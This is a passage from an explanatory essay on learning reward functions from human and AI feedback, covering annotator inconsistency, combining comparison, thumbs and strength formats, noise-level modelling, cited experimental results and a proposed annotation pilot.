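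The answers in each pair were almost equally good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so these figures show the models at their least stable. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such inconsistency often matters little, because it is concentrated in close pairs that have little effect on the overall ranking. But forcing a choice between near-equal answers misleads a learner that treats every win as evidence of a real gap. Yagubyan found that the models regularly picked a winner between answers they had scored almost the same.

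AI annotators also make systematic errors. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that, in a test on search results, swapping the order of two passages changed the verdict in 24% to over 45% of comparisons, depending on the model. More recent models do better but still make this error. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict after the order was reversed in at least 89% of comparisons on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at least 80% on the same criteria, but in only 72% to 76% on significance and clarity. Single ratings also vary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that at least one rating in five differed from the score the same model gave most often.

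Language models usually agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP*, agreement was over 90% for models and nearly 80% for people. The two models that compared research ideas gave the same verdict 82% of the time, while two people did so 44% of the time. High agreement doesn't show that the models are right, because their errors may not be independent. Models trained on similar data may share a bias toward the same style, and a panel of them would then agree on the same mistakes.

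A model's consistency with itself doesn't show that it is right either. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) found that smaller models were generally the most stable when they compared the same arguments several times, but weren't the best at matching human judgements. A model that always preferred the longer argument would be perfectly consistent. To detect such a bias, a developer needs some human judgements of the same pairs, with enough repeats to know how closely any annotator could be expected to match them.

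## Combining formats in one learner

If one format leaves out something a developer needs, a second may supply it. Two formats are incomparable if each can distinguish some pair of reward functions that the other can't, even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable formats leaves less ambiguity than using either alone (Theorem 4.1), because a learner with both kinds of data confuses two reward functions only if neither format can distinguish them.

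Error-free thumbs-up/down ratings and error-free rankings each carry information that the other lacks. In the painkiller example, if answer B became dangerous too, the thumbs would change but the ranking would not. Only the ranking shows that the misspelled answer is worse than the clean one.

Even together, though, the two formats can't distinguish values of 10, 9 and −80 for A, B and C from values of 10, 9 and −1, and the choice of chatbot depends on which set is right. With the first set, the chatbot that always writes B is better. With the second, the chatbot that gives C 5% of the time and A otherwise is better, averaging 9.45 against 9. The theorem guarantees that the second format removes some ambiguity, but not that it removes the ambiguity that matters for this decision. Skalse and colleagues also warn that most of the data sources they studied seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity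 within a single environment, and they suggest collecting data in several. Here the developer still needs a format that measures the size of the gaps between values.

### One formula for each format

A developer could train a separate reward model on each format and average their scores, but a score of 2 from one may not mean the same as a score of 2 from another. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose fitting a single reward function to all the feedback at once. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options $C$, and link every option to an outcome whose reward the learner can evaluate. If $r(c)$ is the reward of the outcome linked to option $c$, the chance of choosing $c$ is

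$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. For a comparison, the options are the two answers, and the formula becomes Bradley–Terry.

The options are less obvious for other formats. Jeon and colleagues treat a thumbs down as the person choosing what they expected over what they got, citing evidence that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. If so, users who get used to a better chatbot will expect more before they approve, and a thumbs up from last year may not mean the same as one from today. For written instructions, the options are the other things the person could have said. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said that instead.

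If people's errors are independent, the probability of all the feedback is the product of the separate probabilities. The learner looks for the reward function that makes this product largest, or equivalently the sum of the logarithms:

$$\log P(\text{all feedback} \mid r) = \sum_i \log P_i(\text{answer}_i \mid r)$$

The developer can use a different formula $P_i$ for each format. For the medical question, three are enough:

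- **Comparison:** the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in value multiplied by $\beta_c$.
- **Thumbs:** the logistic formula for approval, with the answer's distance from the threshold multiplied by $\beta_t$.
- **Strength:** annotators say how many times as much one improvement is worth as another. The logarithm of their answer follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the true ratio, with standard deviation $s$.

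Add an answer D, which only tells the reader to check the packet, and suppose annotators give this feedback:

| Format | Feedback | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 73% prefer A to B. Everyone prefers B to D and D to C. | The order is A, B, D, C, and A is 1 point better than B. |
| Thumbs | Everyone approves A and B, half approve D, and nobody approves C. | D lies on the line between acceptable and unacceptable. |
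| Strength | Replacing D with A is worth 10 times as much as correcting B's spelling. Replacing C with A is worth 90 times as much. | D is 10 points below A, and C is 90 points below A. |

With the line of acceptability at zero, the only values that fit all of this are 10 for A, 9 for B, 0 for D and −80 for C. No single format would have been enough. Even the strength judgements, which give the ratios between the gaps, don't show which answers are acceptable.

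The number of judgements in each format and how noisy they are determine how much that format counts, so the developer doesn't have to decide. But the method assumes that people apply the same values in every format and make independent errors. Both assumptions can fail. People may notice different things when they rate an answer than when they compare it with another, and an annotator who misreads the dose will misjudge the answer in any format.

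### A noise level for each format

People make more mistakes with feedback formats that are harder to use. A learner that assumes the same noise level for every format will therefore misread some of the feedback.

Suppose two answers lie 2 and 4 points above the line of acceptability. Annotators compare them with $\beta_c = 1$, so they choose the better one 88% of the time. They are less careful with thumbs ratings, where $\beta_t = 0.5$, so the answers get 73% and 88% approval. A learner that assumes a $\beta$ of 1 for both formats would infer from the approval rates that the answers are 1 and 2 points above the line, a gap of 1 point, while the comparisons imply a gap of 2. With as many comparisons of the pair as thumbs ratings for each answer, the best fit to both puts the answers 0.8 and 2.5 points above the line, and more data wouldn't correct this error.

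The learner can instead estimate the noise level of thumbs, as long as people judge the same answers in both formats. Here the comparisons give a gap of 2 and the thumbs give a gap of 1, so $\beta_t$ must be half of $\beta_c$. Only the ratio matters, because the developer can set $\beta_c$ to 1 as a choice of units.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when a learner assumes the wrong $\beta$. In simulated grid worlds, a learner that overestimated how reliable people were did much worse than one that underestimated it. Suppose someone chooses between two options and picks the one worth 2 points less. If the learner assumes a $\beta$ of 1, this choice has a probability of about one in eight under the true reward function. If it assumes a $\beta$ of 5, the probability is about one in 22,000, so a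 single mistake practically rules out the true reward function. Underestimating $\beta$ mostly makes the learner more cautious.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when a good estimate isn't available. That is sensible for a single format, but when a learner combines formats, guessing too low for one of them distorts the scale just as guessing too high does.

Researchers estimated $\beta$ by giving people a known goal and counting how often their feedback departed from it. In a study with seven users, the learner received easy comparisons and demonstrations that were hard to give because the controls were slippery. Estimating $\beta$ separately helped with demonstrations and did no harm with comparisons. It helped most when the learner chose which format to ask for next. A chatbot developer could try something similar by giving annotators a made-up scoring rule to follow, though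 people may apply someone else's rule more or less consistently than their own values.

The most informative format also depends on the noise. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations taught a learner most at first and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons could be more informative when people made many mistakes, even if $\beta$ was the same for both formats. Someone giving a very poor demonstration may wander through places that reveal nothing about the goal, while the learner can choose a comparison that is informative whatever the person answers.

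Estimating $\beta$ can't correct for every kind of error. In the simulations, it helped when people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about how things would turn out.

Estimating the noise along with the values also makes the computation harder. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) shows that finding the best reward function is a well-behaved problem if the noise levels are known, as is finding the noise levels if the reward function is known. The joint problem is not well-behaved, so a learner that adjusts the two in turn may settle on a suboptimal solution.

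The learner's estimate depends on the assumed shape of the noise as well as its level. Suppose other comparisons have established that a misspelling lowers an answer's value by 1 point. Three annotators say that replacing the dangerous answer with the correct one is worth 60, 90 and 135 times as much as correcting the misspelling, so the learner estimates the gap between those two answers at 90 points. If 100 other annotators all prefer the correct answer to the dangerous one, the estimate stays at 90. But if one of the 100 clicks on the dangerous answer by mistake, the estimate falls to about 24, because under the logistic formula such a click is practically impossible when the gap is 90. With two wrong clicks it falls to 16. The learner would then choose the chatbot that gives the dangerous dose 5% of the time, since that choice is wrong only if the gap is more than 20. A formula that allows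 2% of clicks to be random restores the estimate to 90 in both cases.

Combining formats can protect a learner from the effects of assuming the wrong noise level. In two grid worlds, *MAVRL* made one of the four formats much noisier than the learner assumed. The learner with all four formats kept at least 90% of its score when the noisier format was comparisons, ratings or stop signals, but only 38% to 50% when it was demonstrations. Learners with a single format kept as little as 10%.

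### Six simulated formats in ten environments

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared more formats than anyone had before. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections, in which an expert improves on a piece of behaviour
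- descriptions, which score a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two descriptions.

They trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, used that model to train an agent, and measured the agent's performance by the true reward.

Comparisons, the standard choice in RLHF, had no general advantage. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions usually produced the best agents, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Descriptions probably did well partly because of how they were simulated. Each one contained the average true reward for one kind of step, while a rating covered up to 50 steps and the learner had to infer which of them accounted for it. People would find it hard to score 10,000 groups of situations, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is difficult to collect.

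Noise widened the differences between formats. Without noise, reward models trained on ratings, comparisons or descriptions all followed the true reward closely in the walking and swimming tasks. As noise increased, those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. Reward models trained on demonstrations were less accurate to begin with but changed less. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially with corrections. The noise followed a simple bell curve, so these results are weak evidence about how people's errors would affect each format.

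Metz and colleagues combined the formats by averaging the scores of the six separate reward models. One version gave less weight to the less certain models. The average matched the best single format for one walking robot but did no better than a typical single format for another. In preliminary tests, pairs of formats did better than either format alone, except for pairs that included corrections, the weakest format in those tests.

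*MAVRL*, by some of the same researchers, replaced the averaging with a shared likelihood. They compared the two methods in four environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward. In three of the environments, averaging scored 55, 47 and 60, while the shared likelihood scored above 93 in each.

The combined learner in that comparison had more feedback in total than a learner with a single format. The researchers therefore ran another test in which every learner had the same number of pieces of feedback. These are the results in the grid worlds, where the total was 64:

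| Grid world | Best single format | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 62 (ratings) | 99 (demonstrations and ratings) | 62 |
| Sparse reward | 70 (comparisons) | 88 (demonstrations and ratings) | 53 |
| Trap | 75 (comparisons) | 76 (comparisons and ratings) | 46 |

Combining two formats worked better than combining all four, probably because using four left too little feedback in each. The table makes the pairs look somewhat better than they are, since the best pair was picked from six and the best single format from only four, and most of the scores have standard errors of 5 to 12 points. In the three environments with more complicated physics, the combinations generally matched or beat the best single format, although in two of those environments several single formats already scored close to 100. The test counted every piece of feedback equally, even though a demonstration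 may take a person much longer to give than a rating.

### Ratings and comparisons for language models

With language models, researchers have mostly combined ratings with comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first rated each of two answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which was better and how strongly they preferred it. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer. The comparisons therefore contained information that the five-point scale had missed.

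The researchers trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on each kind of data and on both in turn:

| Training data | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings | 93.0% |
| Plain comparisons | 91.5% |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then plain comparisons | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

Adding comparisons to ratings helped only when training used the strength of each preference. Even then, the gain was 0.7 points on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, and could be due to chance. RewardBench also tests only the order of the answers in each pair.

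Training on one format after the other can also erase information learned from the first. The model trained on ratings gave scores that usually fell between 0 and 4, like the annotators' ratings, so a developer could use it to reject every answer below 2. After training on comparisons and some further adjustment, the best model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and Wang and colleagues note that such scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same question. Fitting both formats with a shared likelihood would keep the ratings in use throughout training and so preserve the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

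But the dataset isn't ideal for a shared likelihood. The same annotators gave both judgements in one sitting, so their errors were probably not independent. The researchers also filtered out outlying judgements and contested pairs, as in the later HelpSteer3 data. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. A learner that estimated noise from the filtered data would greatly overestimate how reliable annotators are. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, overestimating reliability did more harm than underestimating it.

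*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same data to train reward models from many language models. The reward models trained on ratings did much better than those trained on plain comparisons. The comparisons didn't record how strong a preference was or whether there was a tie, so the difference may be due more to this missing detail than to the use of comparisons.

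*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains on comparisons and ratings together. It argues that accurate ratings also improve comparisons, because if two predicted scores are each off by at most half a point, the gap between them is off by at most one. The reverse isn't true, since the right order doesn't guarantee the right gaps.

### A pilot with 100 annotator hours

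None of these experiments shows which combination is best for a particular developer, but a small pilot can. The pilot should compare formats by hours of work, because judging the strength of a preference takes longer than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It should also test the learner's decisions. Metz and colleagues found that how closely a reward model matched the true reward was a poor guide to how well the resulting agent performed, and accuracy at predicting labels could be just as misleading.

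Suppose the developer has 100 hours of annotators' time:

1. **Choose the items.** Take about 200 questions with several answers each. Include some dangerous answers and some that are barely acceptable, even if these are rare in practice. When comparing chatbots later, weight each kind of answer by how often it really occurs.
2. **Collect three formats.** Spend 25 hours each on comparisons, thumbs and strength judgements of the same answers. If these take 60, 40 and 90 seconds, that gives 1,500 comparisons, 2,250 thumbs and 1,000 strength judgements. Assign annotators to formats at random, and have a few use all three on different days, so that differences between people don't look like differences between formats.
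3. **Repeat some judgements.** Use a tenth of each format's hours to ask the same people again a few days later, with the order of the answers reversed, and offer some annotators the option to abstain.
4. **Check that the formats agree.** Fit the values to the comparisons and strength judgements, then predict the thumbs. If no threshold and noise level can make the predictions fit, people may be applying different standards in different formats, and the developer shouldn't pool them.
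5. **Train several learners.** Give each one 25 hours' worth of data. One might get only comparisons, and another 15 hours of comparisons with 5 hours of each of the other formats. The developer can try many mixtures without collecting anything more.
6. **Test their decisions.** Describe pairs of hypothetical chatbots that differ on three to five questions, as Whitfill and Slocum did, and have each learner choose the better one. Spend the last 25 hours asking new people to make the same choices.

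The last step allows time for 300 choices at five minutes each. The developer should use them on pairs where the learners disagree, because other pairs can't show which learner is better. If two learners disagree in 12% of cases, as in Whitfill and Slocum's experiment, and the mixture is right in 60% of those cases, it makes the better choice 2.4 percentage points more often overall than the other learner.

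Whether 2.4 points justify a more complicated system depends on how much those choices matter, so the people making the test choices should also say how much worse the wrong chatbot would be.
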